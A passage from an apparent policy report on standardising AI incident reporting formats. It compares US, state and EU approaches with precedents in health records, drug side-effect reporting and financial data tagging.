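The order also began to establish a measurement protocol. NIST was to write guidance on red-team testing, and developers would then report results based on it. Until the guidance was ready, they had to report any relevant tests they had run. In September 2024 the department proposed a permanent rule requiring developers to give notice every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months. The department would then send questions, which the developer would have 30 days to answer.

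President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. A later order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), calls Biden's order an "attempt to paralyze this industry". A new president can revoke an executive order on the first day in office, and companies that expect this have less reason to build their systems around a format that rests on one.

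No court decided whether Biden had used the Defense Production Act lawfully. Supporters could point to section 705, which leaves much to the president's discretion, and to the military importance of models that can help with hacking or biological weapons. Critics could reply that Congress passed the Act to secure defence supplies, not to create a standing system of safety reports for commercial software. The argument for the order is fairly strong for a survey of hacking tests, but it would be much weaker for a form that also covered discriminatory loan decisions or postponed operations.

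The revocation left section 705 in place, so a future president could issue a similar order. The FRONTIER Act uses the same training threshold as Biden's revoked order, and CSIS traces the high thresholds in state bills to that order.

### What preemption would do to state forms

Congress can displace state law, and the FRONTIER Act would do so for incident reporting without guaranteeing a federal form in its place.

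The bill may change. It lapses in January, when Democrats take control of the House. Broadband Breakfast reports that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, called in November for "floor preemption", which would leave in place state laws that protect people better than the federal law does.

A floor is easy to apply to deadlines, because 24 hours is stricter than 72, but much harder to apply to forms. Suppose the federal form required the number of people an incident injured, and California's required the number it affected. Neither requirement is plainly more protective. If California's form survived, Larkfield would have to file both, and 20 states with slightly different questions could each claim theirs was better. Congress could avoid this, and keep the common fields comparable, by requiring states to accept the federal form and letting them add a page of their own questions.

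The text from the U.S. House of Representatives already offers states access to federal reports in exchange for losing control of the reporting form. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and the Under Secretary could prescribe how to send them. California would lose the power to design its form but could still see what developers had reported.

Temporary preemption would be worse for formats than either a permanent federal rule or no federal rule. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner). Developers might have adopted a federal form and then faced new state forms when the ban ended. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objects for a different reason. He argues that states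 need to respond to new risks, and said "Three years is a lifetime in AI" at a debate described in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

At the same debate, Matt Schruers of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, said he wanted a consistent national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". He suggested using bodies such as ISO to define what an AI audit measures. A single form would give companies much of that consistency even if states kept different penalties.

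The Trump administration has also tried to displace state laws without Congress, through a December 2025 order that could lead to a national format. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list "onerous" state AI laws, including those that might compel developers to report information in breach of the First Amendment. The FCC's chairman would then have another 90 days to open a proceeding on a federal "reporting and disclosure standard" for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. *FCC to Start Mulling Federal AI Standards, Carr Says* (Roy, 2025) reported that the chairman, Brendan Carr, had promised to do so. But Commerce had still not published its list by June 2026, which the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) said left the FCC "in limbo".

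Even if the FCC went ahead, it would struggle to defend its authority under *Loper Bright*. Congress gave it authority over communication by wire and radio, and an AI model is not a telephone service just because people use it over the internet. In January 2025 an appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike down the FCC's net neutrality rules, which concerned broadband, a subject much closer to the agency's usual work than AI. The California Attorney General and officials from other states have told the FCC that preempting state AI laws is far beyond its authority. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, agrees.

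Two appeals court rulings limited the FCC's power to override state law. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for State AI Regulation* cites a 2016 decision that overturned the FCC's attempt to override state limits on municipal broadband. *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) held that the FCC could not stop states from regulating broadband after saying it lacked the authority to impose such regulation itself.

The order also directed the Federal Trade Commission to explain when its law against deception overrides state AI laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) explains that this concerns state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs. A duty to report a double-booked operating theatre does not alter a model's outputs, so the FTC's theory probably would not override state requirements for incident forms.

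### How one market's form can spread

A government can influence formats outside its borders by making a report a condition of selling in its market. The AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based, and most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Larkfield could avoid the duty only by not offering its model in the EU.

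In 2012, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the influence of EU rules outside the EU the "Brussels effect". It is strongest when a market is too large for companies to abandon and they can't practically make a separate version of their product for each market. Chemical manufacturers, for example, may follow EU rules everywhere because separate production lines cost too much.

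This theory applies only partly to report forms. Larkfield can't easily train one model for Europe and another for Texas, so the safety tests the EU requires will usually cover the model Texans use. But it can easily send a 20-field form to the EU and nothing to Texas. EU law is therefore more likely to spread the evidence behind a report than the report itself.

Larkfield could still end up using the EU form's fields for incidents outside the EU. Suppose the EU form has 20 fields and California's has four, three of which are also on the EU form. Larkfield would probably build one internal database with all 21 fields and export the ones each regulator required. Its staff would then record incidents in Texas in the same database. If every developer did this, a later federal regulator could adopt the EU fields with fairly little extra work, because the records would already exist.

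American states can have similar influence. S&P Global quotes a letter criticizing the RAISE Act because its reach makes New York a "de facto national regulator". Trump's December 2025 order similarly objects that some state laws regulate beyond state borders. The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs whose mothers were kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. A state law that treats local and outside companies alike is not invalid merely because it changes how business works elsewhere. If a state required a common form for models sold there, the requirement would have a good chance of surviving the same challenge.

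The effect is weaker where governments disagree about scope. CSIS found that nine frontier AI frameworks had converged on safety plans, risk assessments, mitigation and transparency, but still differed on which models and harms they covered. A company could use the same database for Europe and America, but the EU would require it to report many events that no American state required, such as breaches of fundamental rights law.

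### Why no international body can compel

International organisations can agree on a format, but they depend on governments to impose it. ISO, for example, is a private association under Swiss law and has no power over companies or states.

The OECD has slightly more power because Article 5 of its founding convention lets it make decisions that bind its members. But all members taking part in a decision must agree, and none is bound until it has completed its own constitutional procedures. The OECD has not used this power for AI incidents. Even if it did, Larkfield would have no duty until a national government passed a law or regulation.

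Trade law gives ISO standards some extra weight. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate. In 2002 Peru used this rule to defeat an EU regulation on which fish could be sold as sardines. But the agreement covers products, and a model offered as an online service may fall outside it. It also constrains only governments that have decided to regulate, and doesn't oblige any government to demand a report.

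Aviation has a stronger system. Under the 1944 Chicago Convention, countries investigate accidents according to common standards and send data to the International Civil Aviation Organization in a common format. But a government that can't follow a standard may notify the organisation that its practice differs, and only national authorities can fine an airline. An equivalent for AI would need a treaty, and the countries with the leading developers would have to join it.

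### Aligning regulators that already have forms

A regulator with all five powers can set its own form but not another regulator's. US cybersecurity shows how difficult it is to get agencies to use a common one. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, run by 22 agencies, and proposed a model form that no agency had to adopt. Three years later, companies in three critical infrastructure sectors were still complaining of conflicting and redundant cybersecurity rules, according to *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations* (Geller, 2026).

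Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and James Lankford, a Republican, have tried twice to fix this. Their latest bill, the *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would put the heads of all the agencies that regulate cybersecurity on one committee, chaired by the National Cyber Director. Within a year, the committee would write a framework with common minimum requirements and draft regulatory language. Three to five agencies would then try it out. An agency would have to consult the committee before issuing or changing a cybersecurity rule, and the committee would report on how well the rule fitted the framework.

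None of this would force an agency to change its form. The committee's reports would be "advisory in nature", agencies would use its draft language "as appropriate", and agencies and companies could decline to join the trial. The bill expressly gives agencies no new authority except the power to waive rules during the trial. The sponsors had, if anything, softened the language since the U.S. Senate's *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act* (2024), which called the committee's response a "determination".

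The process would also be slow. The committee would have a year to write the framework, agencies would have 90 days to start the trial, and a report would be due within a year after that. OMB would then have a year to issue guidance to all agencies. These steps would take about three years and three months if the trial lasts a year, but the bill would let the trial run for seven years.

Congress has not passed even this modest version. A Senate committee approved the 2024 bill and reported it to the full Senate on 2 December 2024, a month before that Congress ended. Peters and Lankford introduced the new bill in May 2025. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Streamlining Federal Cybersecurity Regulations Act of 2025*, still listed it as in committee in September 2026. The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

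Supporters of a soft approach have a reasonable point, because agencies need different information. A bank regulator cares about payments, for example, and a health regulator about patients. Consultation might remove accidental differences, such as two date formats, without a dispute over legal powers, but it is much less likely to remove differences that an agency values or that Congress wrote into a statute.

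The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 lets a company skip its report to the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, if it already sends substantially similar information to another agency that has agreed to share it. In Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026), the National Cyber Director says officials have focused heavily on fitting the final rules into existing requirements. The exemption saves companies work, but CISA may still receive reports of the same kind of event on several different forms.

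To get a single incident form, Congress would have to require every agency, including independent ones such as the SEC, to accept it in place of its own. Congress would also have to amend any statutes whose definitions conflict and name someone to settle disputes. Agencies could still add questions for their own sectors. Such a law would be easier to pass for AI than for cybersecurity, because no federal agency yet has a general AI incident form to defend.

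The Paperwork Reduction Act gives OMB a limited version of this power. OMB can name one agency to collect information on behalf of several, if that would meet their needs and other laws allow the sharing. It could use this to limit the number of new AI forms across the federal government. But OMB can only combine collections that agencies have legal authority to make, and for most AI safety incidents, no federal agency has that authority yet.

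## What health data mandates achieved

No federal agency can yet require a general incident form for AI, but one office has set formats for the records of almost every American hospital. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the share of hospitals with electronic records meeting the government's definition rose from 9% in 2008 to 99% in 2024, while the share of physicians rose from 17% to 91%. Federal certification of this software only began in 2010, so the earliest figures must use a different definition, but that can't explain a change this large. Sharing records between hospitals took much longer to achieve and required a second law.

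### Paying hospitals to go digital

Congress passed the HITECH Act in February 2009 as part of its economic stimulus. Under the Act, Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older people and people on low incomes, began in 2011 to pay hospitals and doctors for "meaningful use" of certified electronic records. From 2015, Medicare paid less to those that did not qualify, but the Act did not order any hospital to buy software. AONL (2017), an association of nurse leaders, puts the incentive programme at $27 billion.

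The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, decided what certified software had to do. A vendor could sell an uncertified product, but its customers would lose the federal money. Certification is still voluntary, according to Healthcare Dive, although some federal and state programmes require certified tools. ONC therefore gained a lot of control over software makers, although it could not order them to do anything.

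Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha tested whether the money worked by comparing hospitals that could receive it with hospitals that could not, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Their 2017 study covered 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals from 2008 to 2015, according to Health Data Management's *HITECH proves pivotal to hospital EHR adoption*. Before the payments, adoption rose by 3.2 percentage points a year among eligible hospitals. Afterwards it rose by 14.2 points a year. University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017) gives the figures for ineligible hospitals as 0.1 and 3.3. Subtracting one group's acceleration from the other's gives an estimate of the law's effect:

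(14.2 − 3.2) − (3.3 − 0.1) = 7.8 percentage points a year

The researchers round this to 8. Over the five years from 2011 to 2015, it adds up to about 39 percentage points.

The calculation assumes that adoption in both groups would have sped up equally without the law. That is doubtful, because eligible hospitals were already adopting faster and new technology often spreads slowly at first and then quickly, so some of their acceleration might have happened anyway. But ineligible hospitals could buy software that the payments had helped to improve, which would make the estimate too low. The exact figure is uncertain, but the payments very probably caused a large part of the increase.

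They were also expensive. Acute care hospitals received $21 billion, or about $4.9 million for each eligible hospital in the study.

### Digital records that did not travel

By 2014, about three quarters of hospitals had adopted electronic health records. But according to Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says*, only 23% did all four things that ONC uses to measure exchange: sending records, receiving them, finding records held elsewhere, and integrating outside data without retyping it. Adler-Milstein and Jha warned that "real challenges remain, particularly in the domains of interoperability and usability", in a passage that Healthcare Dive quotes.

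The early rules explain some of this. In the programme's first stage, a hospital could meet the data-exchange requirement by testing once whether its software could send data. It had to do much more to show that its staff recorded diagnoses and prescriptions electronically. The government was therefore paying hospitals mainly to keep digital records, which they did.

Later rules required certified software to produce patient summaries in a common document format, C-CDA. In 2014, John D'Amore and colleagues examined 91 sample documents from 21 systems and found 615 errors or differences in how the systems expressed data. Some systems misused the standard codes, and vendors made different choices about optional fields. A vendor's software could therefore pass certification and still produce summaries that a competitor's software could not fully use.

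Some companies also had reasons to keep records where they were. A hospital that makes it hard to transfer records may keep more of its patients, and a software maker can charge for every connection to another system. Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) lists restrictive contracts, proprietary interfaces, excessive fees and strategic delays among the practices that worried Congress. Paying hospitals to buy software did not solve the problem of companies gaining from incompatibility.

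### A ban and a required interface

Congress responded in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which banned information blocking. This means any practice likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information, unless the law requires the practice or an exception applies. Software developers and exchange networks break the rule if they know, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere. Doctors and hospitals break it only if they know that the practice is both likely to interfere and unreasonable.

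The Act also required ONC to make certified developers offer an interface that other programs could use "without special effort". ONC chose FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the standards body HL7, and incorporated a particular edition into its rules by reference. Under the older approach, a hospital sent a whole document about a patient. With FHIR, a program requests one kind of record, such as the patient's medications, and gets back a separate entry for each drug, with its code, dose and date in fixed places. ONC's rules also list the minimum data the interface must supply and the vocabularies for coding it.

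The mandate covers data elements, vocabulary and encoding together, which no AI law yet does for incident reports. It does not cover how measurements are taken, so two clinics can take blood pressure differently and record the results in identical fields.

| Step | Legal power | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Payments for using electronic records, from 2011 | HITECH Act, through Medicare and Medicaid | About $27 billion in incentives, then lower Medicare payments for those that did not qualify |
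| Certification of software, from 2010 | Public Health Service Act, s. 3001(c)(5) | Customers needed certified software to get the incentives |
| Ban on information blocking, from April 2021 | Cures Act, s. 4004 | Fines for developers and networks; lower Medicare payments for hospitals and doctors |
| FHIR interface, by the end of 2022 | Cures Act, s. 4002, as a condition of certification | Loss of certification, which can cost customers federal money |

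### What hospitals can do now

Patel and colleagues report results from a 2025 survey of more than 2,500 hospitals. These results are directly comparable with the 2023 figures in Fierce Healthcare. Each percentage is the share of hospitals that did the activity at least sometimes.

| | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Send records | 92% | 96% |
| Receive records | 87% | 93% |
| Find records | 84% | 94% |
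| Integrate records | 78% | 79% |
| All four | 70% | 76% |

Between 50% and 60% of hospitals responded, and those with better systems may have been more willing to respond, so the true figures could be somewhat lower. Hospitals improved least at integration, which depends most on the receiving computer interpreting what arrives, so they have become much better at moving records than at using them automatically.

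It is hard to say how much of the progress came from the Cures Act, because nobody has a comparison group as useful as the ineligible hospitals were for HITECH. The share of hospitals doing all four rose by almost six points a year from 2014 to 2018, from 23% to 46%, before the ban or the FHIR requirement applied to anyone. From 2018 to 2023 it rose by slightly less than five points a year. Progress therefore didn't accelerate, though the Act might have prevented a sharper slowdown, since the last hospitals to connect may be the most difficult.

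In 2025, 73% of hospitals still sent some records by post or fax, compared with 71% in 2018, even though the share using national electronic networks more than doubled to 75%. Between 2023 and 2025, hospitals became less likely to report each of seven obstacles in the survey as a major barrier, and more likely to report it as a minor one. These obstacles still include partners that don't provide data in the requested format and the need for custom-built interfaces.

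Providers that HITECH mostly left out are further behind. Fewer than half of hospitals could exchange structured records with most of the behavioural health facilities they work with. Becker's Hospital Review reports that independent hospitals also lag, as 22% of them routinely did all four things, compared with 53% of hospitals in larger systems.

Doctors see even less of the benefit. In a 2024 questionnaire that family doctors had to complete to keep their certification, 13% said that medication information from elsewhere often arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile. Hardly anyone could skip the questionnaire, so self-selection does not explain the low figure.

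### Enforcement and deregulation in 2026

The ban on information blocking went almost ten years without enforcement. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* reports more than 1,600 complaints to the government's portal by mid-February 2026, mostly from patients and their representatives. That month Thomas Keane, the national coordinator, said there had been no enforcement actions since the Act passed. The regulations took over three years to write, and the government could not fine developers until September 2023.

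On 11 February 2026, ONC announced that it had begun sending letters of nonconformity to some makers of health record software. A company can dispute its letter, and if it loses, it gets a plan for correcting the problem. ONC would withdraw certification only if the company then neglected the plan. Separately, HHS's inspector general can fine a developer or network $1 million per violation, an amount that inflation adjustments raised to $1,327,209 in January, according to PolicyRisk's *HHS Inflates Health Violation Fines for Fairness* (2026).

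The ban may have changed behaviour even without fines. *Fewer health information exchanges say they experience info blocking* (Olsen, 2026) reports ONC's view that fewer companies may be blocking records, though some could be doing it often. A law can work partly because companies fear what a regulator might do, but that fear probably fades the longer the regulator doesn't act.

While ONC was starting to enforce the ban, it was also cutting other requirements. It first proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria, according to Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ONC Certification*. The final rule, released on 26 October 2026, removes 14 and revises seven, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. ONC postponed its proposed changes to the rules on information blocking. The EHR Association (2026), which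 represents makers of health record software, welcomed several of the cuts and also some of ONC's decisions not to go ahead with proposals. Companies that have already built what a mandate requires may not want all of it removed.

ONC says in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that it is removing criteria that don't use FHIR so that it can build future requirements on FHIR.

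On 28 December 2026, the same rule ends the closest thing American health regulation has to a compulsory model card. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool, such as one that warns of possible sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that these cover who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, training data, known risks and performance.

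ONC's reasons were that clinicians rarely opened the cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that other regulators are responsible for the safety of algorithms. It expects the whole rule to save $1.55 billion. Most commenters on the proposal opposed ending the cards. Some argued that ONC was counting the wrong readers, because the cards were mainly useful to the hospital staff who choose software and check its safety. That objection is persuasive, because a purchasing committee that reads a card once, before thousands of clinicians use the tool, might get more from it than all those clinicians combined. Hospitals can now ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, but a small hospital may struggle to get them from a large vendor.

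The two outcomes also had different legal foundations. ONC created the 31 attributes by regulation and could remove them the same way. Congress wrote the ban on information blocking and the duty to offer an interface into the Cures Act, so ONC can change the details but cannot abolish either one. An AI format is more likely to last through a change of government if the duty to use it is in the statute and only the fields are left to the regulator.

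### E2B and reports of side effects

Drug regulators have used a common incident report for much longer. When a patient has a bad reaction to a medicine, the manufacturer may have to tell regulators in several countries about it. E2B is the format for sending these reports, each covering one patient, between companies and regulators and among regulators.

The E2B format comes from the ICH, the International Council for Harmonisation, which drug regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded in 1990. Experts from the regulators and industry draft each guideline together. The regulators publish the draft for comment in their own countries, and they alone adopt the final text. The ICH cannot make anyone use it, so each regulator puts it into force under its own law. Companies had good reason to cooperate because they were preparing different paperwork about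 the same drug for each market. The ICH finished the first version of E2B in 1997. China's regulator joined in 2017, which shows that a few regulators can agree on a format first and add other countries later.

A valid E2B report needs only four things:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter
- at least one suspected drug
- at least one reaction

The E2B format has many other fields, but a company can't delay a report to look for the patient's weight. An E2B report that doesn't identify a suspected drug is invalid, whereas the OECD's AI framework doesn't require the name of the AI system.

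Reporters code each reaction with a term from MedDRA, a medical dictionary updated twice a year. The dictionary marks old terms as no longer current instead of deleting them, so analysts can still read old reports. The form can then stay the same for years while the vocabulary changes.

Each case also has a worldwide identification number, which anyone forwarding the report must keep. With such a number, an analyst would know that Larkfield's report and the hospital's described the same double-booking, despite their different counts of people affected.

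In the United States, a 2014 Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation requires companies to submit their reports electronically, in a form the agency can process. Patients and doctors can use simpler forms through a programme called MedWatch. Wei and Heim describe this arrangement as one system with different formats for different reporters, and suggest that AI incident reporting could work similarly.

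The FDA receives about two million reports a year, far too many for its staff to look for patterns by reading them all. A common format lets a computer look for combinations of drug and reaction that turn up unusually often. One simple method is the proportional reporting ratio. Suppose an AI regulator has 200 incident reports about Larkfield-2, of which 30 involve an agent acting on a live system by mistake. It also has 1,800 reports about other models, of which 90 involve the same error. The ratio is

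(30 / 200) / (90 / 1,800) = 15% / 5% = 3

The error makes up three times as large a share of Larkfield-2's reports as it does of other models' reports. Drug safety researchers often treat a ratio of 2 or more as worth investigating if there are at least three cases and chance is an unlikely explanation. The regulator can calculate this ratio without knowing how many people use each model, which developers might not disclose. However, every report has to name the underlying model in the same field and use the same category for the error. The European Commission's draft template has an ambiguous "model" field, which could easily make the calculation unreliable.

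A high ratio is only a reason to look more closely. News coverage of one Larkfield-2 accident could prompt customers to report similar ones, and the ratio would rise even if the model had not become more dangerous.

A good form also does little about incidents that nobody reports. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. The studies used different methods, and many relied on doctors to report voluntarily, so the figure doesn't measure how companies behave. Still, by then drug regulators had been collecting reports for decades and E2B had existed for nine years.

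Replacing an old version of a format can also take years. The ICH agreed the third version of E2B in 2012, but the EU did not make it compulsory until June 2022. Companies and regulators had to rebuild databases that worked well enough with the old version.

### One outline for every drug application

The ICH's other important format is closer to a safety case. A company that wants to sell a drug has to persuade a regulator that its benefits outweigh its risks. Until the early 2000s, it had to arrange the same evidence differently for Europe, Japan and the United States. In November 2000, the ICH agreed the Common Technical Document, which puts an application into five modules:

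1. Administrative documents, which each region specifies for itself
2. Summaries and overviews of the evidence
3. Manufacturing and quality
4. Laboratory and animal studies
5. Clinical trials

The company makes its argument in its own words in the second module and puts the supporting data in the last three. A reviewer always knows where to find the animal studies, but the company decides what to conclude from them. Each regulator can ask its own questions in the first module without changing the rest. A shared American AI report could include a module like that for California.

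Comparing two drug trials requires more than a common outline. For trials that started after 17 December 2016, the FDA also requires companies to submit each patient's data in standard tables, mostly designed by the standards body CDISC. The FDA keeps these data confidential, and its reviewers can rerun the company's analysis or try a different one. An AI regulator could do the same with a record of every question and attempt in an evaluation.

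Europe and Japan made the Common Technical Document compulsory in 2003. The FDA recommended it but needed more authority to require the electronic version. Congress gave the agency that authority in 2012 through section 745A(a) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires companies to submit drug applications in the electronic format the FDA specifies in guidance.

Section 745A(a) is unusual because the statute creates the obligation and the FDA's guidance only fills in the details. American agencies normally use guidance to explain the law and cannot punish a company for ignoring it. The FDA must invite public comment before it issues the final guidance, and the requirement cannot begin until 24 months after that. The agency can also set criteria for waivers and exemptions.

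The FDA issued its guidance on the electronic Common Technical Document in May 2015, and the format became compulsory for new drug applications in May 2017. The agency will not file an application that doesn't use the format, so the company can't start selling the drug. The format became binding almost five years after the 2012 law, and two of those years were a compulsory wait after the guidance.

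Congress could put a similar provision in the FRONTIER Act, requiring developers to submit model and incident reports in the electronic format that the Under Secretary specifies in final guidance. It could set a shorter wait, such as six months. This would remove the doubt about whether a developer can be fined for using the wrong form. The format would also be easier to change each year than if it were set by a full regulation, though OMB would still have to approve the form. Some companies would object to an agency binding them through guidance. That concern is fair if the guidance can add new duties, but much less so if it can only set the format of information that the statute already requires.

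### What carries over to AI

Payments would have little effect on the largest developers. HITECH's $4.9 million per hospital would be less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company with revenue above $5 billion. Payments could matter to the hospitals, schools and small businesses that use AI, which may be the first to notice when it fails but gain little from filling in a form about somebody else's model. A government that paid them should pay for complete reports in the common format from the beginning. HITECH paid for digital records first, and hospitals are still working on exchanging them 15 years later.

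The FDA's strongest tool is its power to refuse an application, and no American regulator has an equivalent for general-purpose AI models. Even the FRONTIER Act would license outside verifiers, not models. A government buyer comes closest, because it can refuse to consider a bid that lacks the right model report. ONC's certification worked similarly, because customers would lose money if they used uncertified products.

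Rejecting nonconforming submissions is also the wrong way to enforce a format for incident reports. A drug company wants the FDA to accept its application, but a developer that has had an embarrassing accident would be glad for a regulator to send its report back. The regulator should accept the report in any form, start investigating, and fine the developer until it supplies the missing fields.

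Medicine, like accounting, has had generations to settle its basic concepts. Doctors in different countries mostly agree on what a death, a dose or a kidney failure is, and a tablet contains the same drug everywhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can change a model overnight, and the one federal bill that uses the term "loss of control" does not define it. AI incident reports could manage some of this as E2B does, by recording dates, people affected and the model's version in a stable form and keeping types of failure in a separate dictionary updated twice a year. But a dictionary only works if its users agree on what the terms mean, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet agree on what a critical level of hacking ability is.

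The value of a common format also depends on how many organisations report. Thousands of hospitals and hundreds of drug companies do roughly similar things, so a common format saves a great deal of work and makes statistics possible. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so an official could read all their safety cases, and would learn more from a week of questioning the companies than from a ratio based on six reports. Medicine is a much closer comparison for the many organisations that use those models, because their incident reports could soon number in the thousands. A regulator could start with a short form for them, adapted from E2B's four essentials: who was affected, who is reporting, which model and system were involved, and what happened.

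## What financial reporting mandates achieved

Publicly traded American companies prepare their accounts under rules that a private board writes and the government enforces. Since 2009 they have also had to submit the accounts as machine-readable data. The two mandates cover different layers of a common format. The accounting rules serve as a measurement protocol, setting out how to measure things such as revenue, and the data rules cover vocabulary and encoding. Finance settled most of its measurement rules decades before it standardised the files, whereas most proposals for AI begin with the files.

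### A private board with public backing

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and authorized it to prescribe the form of company reports, "the items or details to be shown" in the main accounts, and the methods for preparing them. The SEC could have written all the accounting rules itself, but it left most of the work to accountants. In 1938 it announced that it would presume accounts to be misleading if their methods lacked "substantial authoritative support".

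In 1973 accountants and businesses set up the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), and the SEC said it would treat the board's standards as having "substantial authoritative support". The board cannot punish anyone, but a company that ignores its standards risks having the SEC treat its accounts as misleading.

Congress gave this arrangement a firmer legal basis in 2002, after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act lets the SEC recognise a private body's standards if the body meets certain conditions. For example, most of its trustees must be independent of accounting firms, and it must consider how to keep its standards current. The SEC recognised the FASB under the new law in 2003.

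The same law changed who pays. The board had relied partly on donations from companies and accounting firms, which could threaten to stop giving if they disliked a standard. Companies with publicly traded shares now pay a compulsory fee in proportion to their size, though the smallest are exempt:

fee = amount the board needs × company's market value / market value of all paying companies

If the board needed $40 million and a hypothetical developer, Larkfield, made up 0.5% of the total market value, Larkfield would pay $200,000 whether or not it supported the board's latest proposal.

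Secure funding doesn't remove political pressure. In the early 1990s the Financial Accounting Standards Board wanted companies to count employees' stock options as an expense, which would have reduced the reported profits of many technology companies. The Senate voted 88–9 in 1994 to urge the board to drop the plan. The board let companies put the cost in a footnote instead, and did not make them count it as an expense until 2004. The SEC can also overrule the board, as it did on oil and gas accounting in 1978. That power is a weakness if the experts are meant to be independent, but it also gives an agency that answers to Congress the last word on rules that bind thousands of companies.

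### From volunteers to a mandate

XBRL, the reporting language that the Financial Stability Board later used for its incident format, attaches a tag to each figure in a company's accounts. The tag identifies the figure as, for example, revenue, and links it to a company, a period and a currency. A program can then find every company's revenue, even if one calls it "net sales" and another "turnover". The tags come from a dictionary called a taxonomy, which had more than 15,000 entries when the American mandate began.

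The SEC first tried a voluntary programme in 2005, offering to review volunteers' filings faster, but few companies took part. When the accounting researchers Elizabeth Blankespoor, Brian Miller and Hal White later considered adding voluntary adopters to a study of XBRL, only 69 were available, although thousands of companies file accounts with the SEC. The small reward was not enough to make most companies pay for a format that mainly benefits the people who read their accounts.

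The SEC then made XBRL compulsory in three phases, starting with the companies best able to afford it. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information Processing Costs and Corporate Tax Aggressiveness* (2016), companies whose publicly held shares were worth at least $5 billion had to comply from 2009, other American companies with more than $700 million from 2010, and smaller ones from 2011. Each company could tag a footnote as a single block in its first year, but had to tag the individual amounts from the second. A company that failed to submit the data temporarily lost access to a quicker procedure for selling new shares.

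The mandate got companies to adopt the format, but the early data were poor. Bhattacharya, Cho and Kim (2018), in *Leveling the playing field between large and small institutions*, cite a comparison of all XBRL filings up to September 2009 with the companies' published accounts. About 25% of the filings contained errors. Many were probably simple to correct, such as a missing minus sign, but investors who wanted to rely on the data had to find them first. The SEC required auditors to check the accounts but not the tags, and it limited companies' liability for tagging errors during the first two years.

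Companies could also create their own tags, called extensions, when the taxonomy had nothing suitable. In a sample of filings from April 2009 to June 2010, 40% of these extensions were unnecessary because an equivalent tag already existed. Suppose Larkfield tags its sales as "LarkfieldModelIncome" and a competitor, Norwick, uses the standard "Revenues". Both files are valid XBRL, but a program searching for "Revenues" will find only Norwick's. An AI incident form with an "other" box could have the same problem, so someone would need to read the entries regularly, move those that fit existing categories and create standard categories for the common ones that don't.

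Some of these problems have eased. The FASB has maintained the American taxonomy since 2010, so the same organisation now maintains both the accounting rules and the tags used to report under them. Costs have also fallen for small companies, which paid an average of about $5,500 for XBRL in 2017, 45% less than in 2014, according to a survey by the American accountants' professional body.

Companies originally submitted separate documents for people and computers, and the two could contradict each other. In 2018 the SEC adopted a rule requiring companies to put the machine-readable tags inside the readable report. The American Accounting Association's *Initial Evidence on the Market Impact of the iXBRL Adoption* summarises a study which found that share prices then reflected the information in companies' reports faster. An AI developer could similarly put tags inside its system card, so that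 a reader and a regulator's software would use the same numbers.

### Who benefited from XBRL?

The SEC hoped that XBRL would help small investors catch up with large ones, who could already pay people to type figures into spreadsheets. Blankespoor, Miller and White tested this in a 2014 paper. They looked at trading around the publication of annual reports, before and after the mandate, and compared companies that had to adopt XBRL with similar companies that did not yet have to. Their sample had roughly 1,250 observations, two for each company.

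The researchers' main measure was the gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices for a share. This gap widened for the companies that adopted XBRL, and trading fell, especially in small amounts. Dealers widen the gap when they fear that the other party to a trade knows more than they do, so it should have narrowed if XBRL had put investors on a more equal footing. The researchers concluded that large investors had probably made better use of the new data, although the effect seemed to fade somewhat in later years.

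There is other evidence that few people could use the data at first. When Columbia University surveyed 26 analysts and investors in 2012, only two (8%) used XBRL data in their work.

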